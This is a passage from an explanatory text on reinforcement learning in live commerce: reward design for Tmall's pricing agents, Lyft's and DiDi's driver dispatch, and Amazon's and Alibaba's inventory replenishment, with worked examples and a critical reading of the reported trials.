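The Tmall agents were partly protected from this error because their state included recent sales and traffic, which helped distinguish busy days from quiet ones. These data could not correct for anything that managers knew but the state omitted, such as a promotion due the next day. The Taobao system instead compares each price with a reference price in the same period. Charging £10 rather than £8 reduces the mug seller's revenue by 6.25 per cent in both months, even though demand triples. That percentage is safer to learn than revenue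 itself, provided it also holds in future months.

### Why revenue made a poor reward

A product's revenue depends on how many people see it, and traffic on Tmall fluctuates enough to outweigh the effect of price. An agent rewarded for revenue might favour pricing a kettle at £25 only because it cost £25 on the day it appeared on the home page. Liu and colleagues therefore divided revenue by the number of people who viewed the product. To test this, they compared results at a hundred price levels for more than 1,400 jewellery products and 4,800 sweets. Revenue per visitor gave a more concave curve than revenue did. Such a curve is closer to a single smooth hill, which makes the best price easier to find.

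Dividing by the number of visitors also changes the agent's aim, even when the agent cannot hide a listing. Selling a handbag at a profit of £500 adds £5 to profit per visitor on a day with 100 visitors but only 50 pence on a day with 1,000. An agent with ten handbags left therefore has a reason to save them for quiet days, although each sale earns £500 on either day. Prices can also affect how many people visit. According to *AIGP*, a product's price on Alibaba's platforms influences its exposure and traffic over the following days, through search and recommendations. If a 10 per cent price cut doubles the number of visitors and the same share of them buy, revenue rises by 80 per cent while revenue per visitor falls by 10 per cent.

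Liu and colleagues found that the ratio worked well for luxury goods on clearance. Few visitors buy these goods, but the share who do responds to the price, and limited stock gives the task a clear end. Over 90 days, the correlation between price level and revenue per visitor was −0.57 for 2,000 luxury products, so the ratio tended to rise when prices fell. For 4,000 fast-moving goods (everyday products that sell in large numbers), the correlation was only 0.15. These figures do not measure the effect of price, because discounts often coincide with promotions. But the researchers concluded from them that training on the ratio might never converge for fast-moving goods.

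For those products they used the change in the ratio, which they call the difference of revenue conversion rates (DRCR). Let x₁ be revenue per visitor on the first day of training, x₂ the figure on the second day, and so on, with x₀ for the day before. With a lag of one day, the reward on day t is

x_t − x_{t−1}

The agent gets a positive reward whenever revenue per visitor rises.

### What subtracting yesterday's figure does

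It may look as if this reward pays an agent for constant growth rather than for a high level. Adding up the discounted rewards shows otherwise:

(x₁ − x₀) + γ(x₂ − x₁) + γ²(x₃ − x₂) + …

Here x₁ appears once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of −γ, which leaves 1 − γ. In the same way, x₂ keeps a weight of γ(1 − γ), and so on for every later day. Over an endless horizon the total is therefore

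(1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …) − x₀

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the total the agent would accumulate if its reward were revenue per visitor itself. The total under the difference reward is this figure multiplied by a positive constant, minus a starting figure that the agent can't change, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. An agent can't gain by depressing sales one day to collect the recovery the next, because at γ = 0.99 a £1 dip subtracts £1 from its total and the recovery adds back only 99 pence.

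The same result follows from potential-based shaping, since

x_t − x_{t−1} = (1 − γ)x_t + [γx_t − x_{t−1}]

The part in square brackets is a shaping bonus whose potential is yesterday's revenue per visitor. DRCR therefore has all the faults of revenue per visitor as an objective. For example, it doesn't account for costs or for visitors who never arrive. Any improvement from using DRCR must come from making the agent's learning easier.

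One likely reason is scale. If the reward is the level, a policy that steadily earns £3 per visitor has a value of £300 at γ = 0.99. A policy that earned £3.03 would have a value of £303, and a small error in the network's estimate could hide the gain. With the difference reward, the steady policy has a value of zero, so the network doesn't have to estimate a large total that is almost the same for every price.

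Subtraction also removes influences that last longer than a day, such as the season or the product's popularity. But it adds yesterday's random variation to today's. If revenue per visitor has the same variance every day and a correlation of ρ between one day and the next, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the level. The difference is less noisy only if ρ is above 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't report this correlation. But in their tests on past data, the DRCR agent performed better and more steadily than one rewarded for the level.

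The argument changes if the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of days, T. No later reward subtracts the final day's figure, so the total becomes

(1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²x_{T−1}) + γᵀ⁻¹x_T − x₀

With γ = 0.99 and a 30-day season, the last day carries about 75 per cent of the weight and the other 29 days share the rest. Suppose the mug seller earned £3 per visitor before the season. It can keep earning that every day, or it can charge so much that it earns only £2 per visitor for 29 days, then hold a sale that brings in £4 per visitor on the last. The second plan earns far less over the month, but its difference reward is 0.49, against zero for the steady plan.

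Tmall's daily pricing of fast-moving goods avoided this problem because Liu and colleagues modelled it as a task without an end. Clearance pricing, however, ends when the stock runs out. Liu and colleagues suggest that DRCR can work there too, but the designer would need to correct the last reward by setting the final potential to zero.

### The live trials

The clearance trial covered 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten items of each in stock. A DQN agent, pre-trained on 90 days of records, chose among nine discount levels and received profit per visitor as its reward. Managers priced 2,000 similar products by hand. Both groups sold at ordinary prices for 15 days, and the clearance ran for the next 15.

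| Average per visitor, rescaled | Agent | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, days 1–15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Revenue, days 16–30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Profit, days 1–15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Profit, days 16–30 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The managers raised revenue by selling below cost, while the agent made a profit on most days. On day 26 the agent also priced at a loss, and both revenue and profit per visitor then rose for the rest of the season. Liu and colleagues regard this loss as a useful sacrifice, which a discount factor of 0.99 should allow, but we can't tell from one instance whether the loss caused the recovery. They also don't report how much stock each group had left. If the managers were trying to clear the shelves, profit per visitor is an incomplete measure of their work.

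In the other trial, agents priced 1,000 fast-moving products from 200 categories, while managers priced 3,000 similar products for comparison. In the first month, a DQN agent with 100 price bands scored 5.10 on an index where the managers scored 1.00. The researchers then divided the 1,000 products at random between DQN and DDPG. Over the second month, DDPG scored 6.07 and DQN 5.03, with the managers again at 1.00.

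### How much the comparison can support

These results come from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. In the luxury trial, profit per visitor rose by 0.10 in the agent's group and fell by 0.10 in the managers' group, so the estimated effect is 0.20 on the rescaled measure. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed equally had managers set the prices in both.

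For fast-moving goods, Liu and colleagues measured the change in revenue per visitor from the same day a year earlier, to remove the effects of seasons and annual promotions. To check that the two groups of products were comparable, they ran both under one pricing policy for 30 days, and the measure averaged 1.00 for one group and 0.99 for the other. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one month, and the products were matched by brand, category and sales pattern rather than assigned at random.

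Matching similar products creates its own problem, because similar products compete. If the agent lowers the price of one shampoo and buyers switch to it from another of the same brand, the agent's group gains and the comparison group loses. The index then shows a large gap even if the platform sells no more shampoo overall.

Liu and colleagues ruled out an ordinary randomised trial because, they write, it is illegal to show customers different prices at the same time. A company can still assign whole products at random, as they did in the second month. Their comparison between DDPG and DQN is therefore fairer than their comparison of either agent with the managers, although they give no margin of error for the comparison between the two agents.

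A high index score can also reflect a small gain. A score of 5.10 means that revenue per visitor grew 5.10 times as much under the agent as under the managers, but its growth under the managers is unknown. If it grew from £3.00 to £3.01 over the year under the managers, it would have grown from £3.00 to about £3.05 under the agent, a gain of less than 2 per cent.

The index is similar to the reward the agents trained on. Both favour policies that raise revenue per visitor, though the reward used a one-day lag and the index a one-year lag. The managers usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue disappointed them. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from repricing every day, which a simple rule could also have done. The index leaves out profit, and it doesn't show whether buyers gained, since revenue per visitor can rise because more people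 buy or because each buyer pays more.

### Live pricing since the Tmall trials

There is still little published evidence on reinforcement learning in live pricing. The part of Rawat's 2026 survey on marketplaces and pricing includes only two systems that learned to set prices or discounts, Tmall's from 2018 and China Lodging Group's from 2015. Companies may run others without publishing the results.

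The closest recent successor is *AIGP*, which sets daily discounts for new products on Tao Factory, a marketplace within Taobao. It begins with a value function trained on more than five million records from six months of past pricing. Each action is a change in the discount rather than a price, so experience with expensive products can inform the pricing of cheap ones. Like DRCR, it subtracts a benchmark from the reward, but its benchmark is the average for successful products in the same category. A single product's price has almost no effect on that average, so subtracting the average removes differences in popularity without letting the agent raise its reward by lowering the benchmark.

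When an agent trains only on records, as Tmall's agents did during pre-training, the highest-valued price in the Q-learning update may be one that nobody has charged and the network has overrated. *AIGP* avoids this problem by estimating the value of a state from the better results among prices that people actually charged. It then uses the value function only to rank a set of permitted discounts. About 60 per cent of the training records come from the products with the highest sales in their group, which favours skilful pricing but also products that sold well for other reasons.

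A large language model proposes the discounts, using sales figures, reviews and pricing guidelines. Further training teaches it to prefer the discounts that the value function ranks higher. In a randomised trial of about 200,000 products over more than 60 days, the full system raised the total value of goods sold over 14 days by 13.21 per cent and return on investment by 7.59 per cent, compared with an older system that forecasts how sales respond to price. A version trained only to imitate good written answers, without the value function, raised the value of goods sold by 7.85 per cent, so learning from long-term results seems to have added about five percentage points. However, a much larger language model with no special training raised it by 10.50 per cent using the same kind of information. *AIGP* gives no margins of error for these figures.

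The trial also tested an earlier reinforcement learning system against the forecasting system, which is the most direct live comparison of the two approaches available. The reinforcement learning system raised sales by 9.04 per cent and return on investment by 3.46 per cent over 14 days. The share of products that reached their sales and return targets rose by only 0.88 per cent.

DDPG did best at Tmall but worst in *AIGP*'s tests on past data. Those tests scored policies partly with the project's own value function and partly by how closely they matched experts' discounts, and *AIGP* never tested DDPG live. Still, the result is consistent with a known weakness of DDPG, whose actor moves towards whatever price the critic rates highest and so can drift to prices where the critic has little data. Choosing prices from a list is less precise but limits such errors. The Tmall trial lasted one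 month, so neither result settles which approach is better.

Larger live tests have used methods other than reinforcement learning. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fashion retailer Zalando prices its sales campaigns. The system forecasts demand at each discount, then picks the discount with the best weighted mix of revenue and long-term profit. It values each unsold item at the average profit it is likely to earn later. This estimate, a single number per product, partly serves as a value function. If a jacket would earn £12 after the campaign, selling it now for a profit of £10 counts as a loss of £2.

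Birr and colleagues ran 23 tests in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024. They randomly assigned clusters of products to limit switching between similar items, which could have distorted Tmall's results. Profit was 6 per cent higher than under the earlier, partly manual process, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 to 11.03 per cent. Revenue did not clearly change. Zalando now uses the system for most of its algorithmic pricing during campaigns, although staff still choose how much weight to give revenue.

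The Taobao system in *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* picks the price with the best predicted result at the next step, without considering later steps. In a randomised test on about 280,000 products in March and April 2026, it raised the value of goods sold by 1.16 per cent, the number of purchases by 1.70 per cent and commission by 1.51 per cent. Since purchases grew faster than their total value, the average purchase was about half a per cent cheaper, through lower prices or a shift to cheaper products. On past data, the method's prices had scored 28 per cent better than those sellers actually charged, though the live test may have compared the method with a stronger system.

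*D³-Subsidy* (2026) reports a live test at the ride-hailing company DiDi of a learned policy for driver subsidies, which are part of the price the platform pays for a trip. The test assigned orders at random, but it ran in a single city for one week, which is too short to show whether drivers change their working habits in response.

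## Training agents to match drivers with riders

Prices and subsidies influence how many riders and drivers turn up, but a ride-hailing platform still has to decide which driver collects which rider. This decision is known as matching or dispatch, and DiDi and Lyft have both used reinforcement learning for it in live markets.

### Why the nearest driver is often the wrong choice

The obvious rule of sending each rider the nearest free driver can make total pickup time longer than necessary. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, show how this can happen at Lyft with an example of two drivers. A rider requests a car when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two minutes away, so B gets the trip. A minute later, a second rider requests a car. This rider is five minutes from B and ten from A, but only A is still free. The two pickups take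 12 minutes in total. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second would have taken 8.

The platform has to consider both requests together to find the better pairing. Lyft collects requests and free drivers for a few seconds and then matches them all at once, which is known as batch matching. A batch this short would still miss a rider who appears a minute later, so Lyft sometimes swaps drivers after matching them. A platform could also delay the first match. Longer delays allow better matches, but riders who don't yet know when a car will come may try another app.

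Long pickups do the most harm when drivers are scarce. If each trip takes 15 minutes, a driver can complete three an hour with 5-minute pickups but only two with 15-minute pickups. Drivers are then free less often, so the nearest free driver tends to be even further away. Researchers call this spiral the wild goose chase.

### The batch assignment problem

For every possible match between a rider i and a driver j, the platform calculates a weight w(i, j) that measures how good the match is. It then sets a(i, j) to 1 if it makes the match and 0 if it doesn't, so as to maximise

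Σ w(i, j) × a(i, j), summed over all riders i and drivers j

subject to two constraints:

Σ a(i, j) ≤ 1 for every driver j, summed over riders

Σ a(i, j) ≤ 1 for every rider i, summed over drivers

The constraints limit each driver to one rider and each rider to one driver. A conventional optimiser, such as the Hungarian method, finds the best solution. To keep the problem small, the platform first rules out unsuitable pairs, such as those that are too far apart.

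The weights determine which matches the optimiser makes. Suppose the weight is 20 minus the pickup time in minutes. In Lyft's example, sending B to the first rider gives a total of 18 + 10 = 28, and the better pairing gives 17 + 15 = 32. Without the 20, every match would lower the total, so the optimiser would leave everyone unmatched, which the constraints allow.

### How learning changes the weights

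Pickup time doesn't reflect where a trip leaves the driver. To account for this, Lyft and DiDi use the driver agents described earlier, which are rewarded with fares. Their shared value function V(s) estimates how much an average driver at a given place and time will earn from then on. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who both start in Oakland, California, at 7 am. One earns $300 before logging off, and the other stops early with $150, so the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

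Lyft corrects the estimate after each match:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination at the time of arrival, and d is how long the trip takes. The update resembles Q-learning but has no maximum, because it evaluates the matches the platform actually makes. A longer trip delays the driver's later earnings, so the update discounts them more. If a driver stays idle, r is zero and d is four seconds, which lowers the estimate slightly.

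The value of a trip is what it adds to the driver's expected earnings:

r + (1 − p) × (γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

where r is now the expected fare and p is the probability that the trip is cancelled. Subtracting V(s) accounts for what the driver could expect to earn by staying available. Lyft uses the result as the weight w(i, j), and the optimiser makes the assignment. The new matches then update the value function, which changes the weights for the next batch.

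If we ignore pickup times and cancellations, the weight splits into a part that depends only on the trip (the fare and the value of the destination) and a part that depends only on the driver, V(s). The learned values therefore affect which riders get a car and which drivers stay available, but not how the chosen drivers and riders are paired. The pairing depends on pickup times and cancellation risks, which vary from pair to pair.

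### When the higher fare loses

In an invented example, a driver is free in a city centre at 5 pm and can expect to earn £60 over the rest of the evening. One nearby rider wants a £30 trip to a village, and another wants an £18 trip to a railway station. Both trips take half an hour, and the discount factor for that period is 0.9.

| | Village | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | £30 | £18 |
| Expected earnings from there | £20 | £50 |
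| Expected earnings after discounting | £18 | £45 |
| Expected earnings given up in the centre | £60 | £60 |
| Weight of the match | −£12 | £3 |

With the learned values, the optimiser chooses the trip to the station. Based on fares alone, it would choose the village, where the driver would then find few passengers. The village fare would have to be £45 for the two trips to be equally good.

Suppose a second driver is free in a quiet suburb, with expected earnings of £35, and can reach both riders just as quickly. The weights for this driver are £13 for the village and £28 for the station. If both trips go ahead, the total weight is £16, whichever driver takes which. The optimiser can get £28 by sending the suburban driver to the station, which leaves the other driver idle and the village rider without a car.

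### Lyft's deployment

Lyft's matching system continuously updates its estimates of a driver's value from live requests, unlike ride-hailing systems that stay fixed between releases. When demand rose and drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the estimated value of a driver there was higher than in the previous week.

Lyft's value function is a weighted sum of learned numbers for features such as the zone, the time and the type of vehicle, so a zone with few recent trips can still get a reasonable estimate. Lyft chose this approach over a deep network, which it considered too opaque for such an important system.

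In 2021 Lyft tested the system in most of its markets with switchback experiments, which switched all riders and drivers in a region back and forth between the old and new matching. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading because both groups would have drawn on the same drivers. Under the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 per cent, rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and the share of rides rated five stars rose by 1 per cent. These are relative changes, so if Lyft had previously found no driver for 5 in every 100 requests, that number would fall to about 4.4.

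Lyft estimated that the system would increase its annual revenue by more than $30 million, and later in 2021 introduced it everywhere the company operated. Azagirre and colleagues suggest using the approach for food and parcel delivery, which involve similar matching decisions.

Lyft was recovering from the pandemic at the time, and drivers were scarce. In the simulations in *One Step is Enough* (2025), different dispatch methods performed about equally well before 8 am, when there were plenty of idle cars, but their performance diverged as demand grew. Lyft's gains might therefore be smaller in a market with enough drivers.

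### DiDi's deployment

DiDi's system also learns values from live requests, but it combines them with the fare differently. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, give the weight of a match as

c × [ w₁ × fare + w₂ × change in value − w₃ × penalty ]

where c is the probability that the trip goes ahead and the penalty can cover pickup distance or waiting time. The system rescales all three terms to lie between 0 and 1 so that the company can set their relative importance. In one city, tuning in a simulator produced a weight on the fare that fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end. The value function knows little early in the day, so the system relies more on fares until it has seen enough trips.

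For two weeks in five cities, DiDi switched every three hours between this system and its standard matching, which didn't account for anything beyond the current batch.

| Ride requests in the test | Total driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| 4.5 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| 1.0 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| 0.5 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
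| 0.2 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |

Driver income rose by an average of 1.34 per cent across the five cities, weighted by each city's number of requests. The two largest cities account for 86 per cent of that weight, and the unweighted average is only 0.58 per cent. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that short-sighted matching already works well in smaller cities because drivers and riders there are so spread out. They give no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

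In the city with 4.5 million requests, income rose much more than the number of completed trips. If both systems received the same number of requests, average income per completed trip rose by about 1.7 per cent. Most of the extra income therefore came from more expensive trips rather than additional trips, which is consistent with a system that gives higher fares more weight.

In late December 2021, DiDi made the system its main dispatch method in one major international city. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city with 36 others that kept the old matching method and estimated an improvement of about 5.3 per cent. However, they measured this on an undisclosed mixture of metrics, and only shortly after the holiday-season launch.

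They also argue that the five-city test underestimated long-term effects. Lyft's experience supports this, because most of its market measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch. This settling period would have taken up most of each three-hour block at DiDi.

### Live results from 2025 and 2026

DiDi has since tested systems that rely less on long-term predictions. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes one that briefly delays unpromising matches in case better ones appear. A neural network summarises each possible match, and a learning rule called a contextual bandit sorts the matches into tiers by how badly they are likely to turn out. The bandit learns the immediate reward of each action without estimating the value of later states. A separate calculation sets the delay for each tier and limits how often the system delays trips that would have gone ahead anyway.

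The reward is +1 for a completed trip and negative for a cancellation, with a larger penalty if the rider cancels than if the driver does. DiDi then adjusts this reward, giving more for long delays that screen out bad matches and penalising those that hold up good ones. It also adds a small term for waiting and pickup times, to discourage delays when the rider has already waited a long time.

DiDi tested the system in five Brazilian cities for 21 days from December 2025, switching between it and the previous rules every half-hour. DiDi also tried other rewards on live traffic.

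| Reward | Share of trips completed | Driver income |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +0.49% | +0.50% |
| Higher penalty when drivers cancel | +0.33% | +0.43% |
| No adjustment for useful or needless delays | −0.47% | +0.03% |
| No waiting-time term | +0.07% | −0.29% |
| Neither adjustment | −1.76% | −1.85% |

Live comparisons show how much a system's performance depends on the choice of reward. Without either adjustment to the reward, DiDi's system performed worse than the rules it was meant to replace. DiDi needed adjustments that changed the best policy, because the basic reward did not do enough to discourage needless delays. Potential-based shaping would not have worked, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

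The full reward also reduced rider cancellations by about 2 per cent, both before and after a driver accepted. Driver cancellations fell by 0.92 per cent, but this was not statistically significant. The system now runs across DiDi's Brazilian market.

*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the separate optimiser. A single neural network takes in the whole batch, chooses a match, removes that rider and driver, and repeats until no possible matches remain. It learns mainly from past matches that led to completed trips, so its training is closer to imitation than to trial and error, though its inputs still include an estimate of future value. In 14-day tests in three cities, it raised the share of requests completed by 3.86 per cent and driver income by 2.99 per cent, and cut average pickup time by 1.84 per cent, compared with DiDi's existing system.

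DiDi also compared older methods with its existing system in a simulator. The 2021 algorithm completed 0.48 to 0.71 per cent fewer trips than the existing system, depending on the city. DiDi's standard matching has probably improved since 2021, which would make it harder to beat. But the simulator predicts the size of an effect poorly. In the one city where DiDi tested *GenMatch* both ways, completions rose by 1.17 per cent in the simulator and 5.37 per cent in live use.

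### What driver earnings leave out

A reward based on fares does not directly account for riders' interests. In the village example, the system loses only the fare when it leaves a rider without a car, and the drivers can more than make that up elsewhere. Lyft's riders did better on average because fewer requests went unserved, but service could still have been worse for people travelling to remote places. Neither Lyft nor DiDi breaks down its results by destination.

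A platform can add riders' interests to the reward, as DiDi does with its penalties for waiting and cancellation. *Triple-BERT* (2025) uses a reward with five weighted terms meant to represent the platform, workers and customers. The platform still sets the weights, so it decides how many minutes of waiting are worth an extra pound of income.

A reward based on fares also leaves out drivers' costs. Qin and colleagues cite a figure showing that ride-hailing vehicles in one large city spent up to 41 per cent of their time without a passenger. The value function accounts for some of this time, because a driver who has to return empty from the village earns fewer fares that evening, but it doesn't account for the fuel. If driving costs 30 pence a mile, an extra five miles to a pickup costs the driver £1.50, but the reward falls only by the value of the lost time.

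The assignment problem also does not account for how the gains are divided between drivers. When both trips go ahead in the village example, the total gain is £16 whichever driver takes which trip, so the optimiser scores both assignments equally. If the city-centre driver goes to the station, that driver gains £3 and the suburban driver gains £13. If they swap trips, the city-centre driver loses £12 and the suburban driver gains £28.

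To correct this, the platform could add a bonus to every match for drivers who have earned little that day. This would help them get a trip, but not a better one, because the bonus is the same whichever trip they take. If every driver would get a trip anyway, the bonus changes nothing. Multiplying those drivers' weights instead affects which trip they get. If the city-centre driver's weights count one and a half times, sending that driver to the station scores £17.50 in total and sending the suburban driver there scores £10. The platform would still need to decide whether fairness means equal pay per hour, equal waiting between trips or something else.

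There is little published evidence on which drivers gained. Azagirre and colleagues report better earning opportunities for Lyft's drivers but give no figure for their pay. DiDi reports drivers' total income but not how it was divided among them, and the total closely follows the platform's own sales. In the *GenMatch* tests, for example, driver income rose by 2.99 per cent and the total value of trips by 2.97 per cent. A test that lasts a few weeks also can't show whether higher earnings attract more drivers, who would then compete for the same trips.

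Employees of Lyft or DiDi wrote or co-wrote all these accounts of live tests, and the companies chose the cities, the measures and the systems used for comparison. To check the results, independent researchers would need each driver's hours and earnings before and after the change, which the platforms hold. They would also need drivers' fuel and other costs, which the platforms may not know.

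## Training an agent to replenish stock

A shop can prepare for demand by buying stock in advance, whereas a ride-hailing platform can't store drivers for a busy evening. The shop has to order before it knows what customers will want, and the goods arrive after a delay called the lead time. If it orders too little, customers buy elsewhere, and if it orders too much, it pays to store the excess. Amazon and Alibaba have both trained agents to make this decision and published results from live use.

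### What a shortage and a surplus cost

Textbooks score an ordering policy by the cost of its shortages and surpluses. In the version that Xie, Hao and colleagues give in *DeepStock* (2026), an account of replenishment at Alibaba's Tmall, the loss on day t is

b × max(d_t − I_t, 0) + h × max(I_t − d_t, 0)

Here d_t is the day's demand, I_t is the stock available that morning, b is the cost of a lost sale and h is the cost of keeping one unsold item overnight. The agent's reward is the negative of this loss.

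Suppose the kettle seller makes £5 on each kettle and pays 10 pence a night to store one, so b is £5 and h is 10 pence. Orders take a week to arrive, so the seller ordered Saturday morning's 20 kettles the previous Saturday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in the morning | 30 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Demand | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
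| Lost sales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock in the evening | 24 | 19 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 10 |

Friday's five lost sales cost £25. The evening stocks add up to 83, so storage costs £8.30 and the week's loss is £33.30. With six more kettles on Monday morning, the seller would have met all the demand and lost only £11, all of it on storage. But the seller would have had to order those six at least a week earlier.

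If each order had to cover only one day, the newsvendor rule would give the best quantity. An extra kettle saves b if demand exceeds stock and costs h if it doesn't, so the seller should add kettles until the chance of meeting all demand reaches b / (b + h), which is 98 per cent here. For longer lead times, retailers often set a target for the total stock on the shelf and on order, called the base stock, and order enough to reach it.

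In simple models, a base-stock policy is the best possible if customers wait for late deliveries. But *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15 to 23 per cent of customers were willing to postpone a purchase when an item was out of stock. When customers won't wait and lead times are long, a base-stock policy can do worse than ordering the same quantity every time. No simple formula gives the best policy in that case, which is why researchers turned to learning agents.

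### Replaying past demand

A pricing agent can't learn from sales records what would have happened at a different price, because the price affects how many people buy. An ordering agent may not have this problem, because someone who wants a kettle in March probably wants it regardless of how many the seller ordered in February. Madeka and colleagues assume that orders have no effect on demand, prices, costs or lead times. They make this assumption about prices because retailers often change them to match competitors.

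Under this assumption, the simulator can test any ordering policy on the same recorded demand by replaying that demand week by week and recalculating only the stock. In the kettle example, the same method gave Friday's sales with six more kettles in stock.

Madeka and colleagues also proved how accurate such a test is. Suppose a company uses M products to compare N policies over T weeks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the simulated average reward per product is within

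(R_max − R_min) × T × √[ ln(2N/δ) / 2M ]

of its true expected value for every policy at once, where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible weekly rewards. Quadrupling the number of products halves this margin. At δ = 0.05, comparing a million policies instead of a thousand widens it by less than 30 per cent. In general reinforcement learning, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that products' histories are independent, however, and a recession or a hard winter affects thousands of products together. The real margin is probably wider.

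Sales records also understate demand. The kettle seller's records for Friday show four sales, although nine people wanted a kettle. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from page views. If 120 people view a kettle while it is in stock and six buy it, the purchase rate is 5 per cent. If another 80 view it after it sells out, the estimate adds four lost sales. Alibaba instead extrapolates from the time of day the stock ran out.

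### When the replay is wrong

The replay is unreliable if orders affect what customers or suppliers do. A product that is often out of stock may fall in the search results and attract fewer visitors. A shop with too many kettles may cut the price, which raises demand. Customers who can't get one kettle may buy another, so a shortage of one product can raise demand for another.

*Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) explains that a new policy for regional warehouses would spread stock in ways that past records don't cover, so a simulator must predict how orders would be fulfilled from those positions. Shared warehouse space causes a different problem because, as *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) describes, a company has thousands of product histories to learn from but only one history of how full its warehouses were.

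*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a replay simulator with two live deployments, one covering about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 for three months. The researchers gave the simulator the actual demand and lead times and restarted it from the true stock levels each week. Its weekly totals for arriving goods were still wrong by 13.2 per cent on average in the first deployment and 11.8 per cent in the second.

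In the first deployment, the simulator predicted sales and stock for individual products better than it predicted arrivals and orders. R², which equals 1 when predictions are perfect, was 0.92 for sales and 0.81 for stock, but only 0.47 for arrivals and 0.24 for orders. This is fairly reassuring, because errors in sales and stock matter most for an agent's profit. The weaker predictions of arrivals are a bigger concern for warehouse managers who need to plan for deliveries. Even so, a forecasting model trained on simulated data predicted arrivals under the new policy better than one trained on real data from older policies.

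### Differentiating through the simulator

In a replay simulator, every step from an order to the resulting profit is arithmetic, so a computer can calculate how a slightly larger order would change the total. Suppose the agent orders an extra kettle for £20 in week 3 and it arrives in week 5. If the seller would otherwise have run out that week, the kettle sells for £25 and profit rises by £5, ignoring discounting. If the kettle is still unsold and worthless at the end of the replay, profit falls by £20. Training combines these effects across all weeks and products, then adjusts the network to order more in situations where an extra unit raises profit and less where it lowers profit. Madeka and colleagues call this method DirectBackprop.

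PPO and DDPG don't use this arithmetic. PPO needs many trial orders to tell whether a good result came from the order or from a lucky week, and DDPG relies on its critic's estimate of each order's value.

DirectBackprop has difficulty when orders must be in whole units. Increasing an order from 20.1 kettles to 20.2 changes nothing if both round to 20, so the calculated effect is zero. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) describes workarounds that smooth the rounding during training. It also notes that an existing method for keeping orders within a limit works for one limit but not for several that depend on one another.

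Amazon's reward is simply the cash flow from each product:

price × min(demand, stock) − purchase cost × quantity ordered

A lost sale needs no separate penalty because it already reduces revenue. But the formula has no explicit charge for storage, so only the purchase cost and the discount factor discourage the agent from ordering too early or too much.

Madeka and colleagues trained agents on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested them on 19 later weeks. They scored each policy relative to one that knew the future, which was given a score of 100. When every policy started with the stock left by a newsvendor policy, DirectBackprop scored 79.3 and the newsvendor policy scored 65.5. Augmented random search, which tries random changes to the network's weights, scored 78.1. Two actor-critic methods scored 71.2 and 70.5, while a simple rule that adjusted the newsvendor quantity for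 lead times scored 74.3. The simple rule therefore achieved most of DirectBackprop's improvement over the newsvendor policy without a neural network.

### Amazon's three trials

The first live trial randomly divided 10,000 products between DirectBackprop and Amazon's existing newsvendor system for 26 weeks. Madeka and colleagues report that the agent held 12 per cent less stock, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and that revenue did not change significantly. They don't give a margin of error for revenue, so a modest loss remains possible.

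Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) report the same trial again in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, along with two later trials that each lasted several months and covered thousands of products. They estimate that stock fell by 15.2 per cent in the first trial, which is within the original margin of error.

| Change compared with the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
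|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |

In the first trial the agent ordered much more, yet held less stock and sold about the same amount. Andaz and colleagues don't explain this. Suppliers may have failed to deliver many of the extra units. The agent had trained in a simulator where every order arrived in full and in a single delivery. If real suppliers sent only part of an order, the agent's stock would fall below the level it had planned for, and it would order again.

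For the later trials, Amazon trained the agent with a more realistic model of deliveries. A supplier may have only 80 of the 100 kettles in an order, and may send 40 after one week and 40 after three. Amazon may also round the order to fill whole cases or meet a minimum quantity. A neural network learned these patterns from the purchase orders of 250,000 products, and the simulator used it to generate deliveries. The new agent learned to order more of a product when its supplier often delivered less than the full quantity.

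To keep the simulator differentiable, Andaz and colleagues treat the delivered share of each order as fixed when they calculate the effect of ordering more. If 80 of 100 kettles arrive, they assume that ordering one more would bring another 0.8 of a kettle. But if the supplier had only 80 kettles, ordering more would bring none. The method can therefore overstate the benefit of ordering more from a supplier that has run out.

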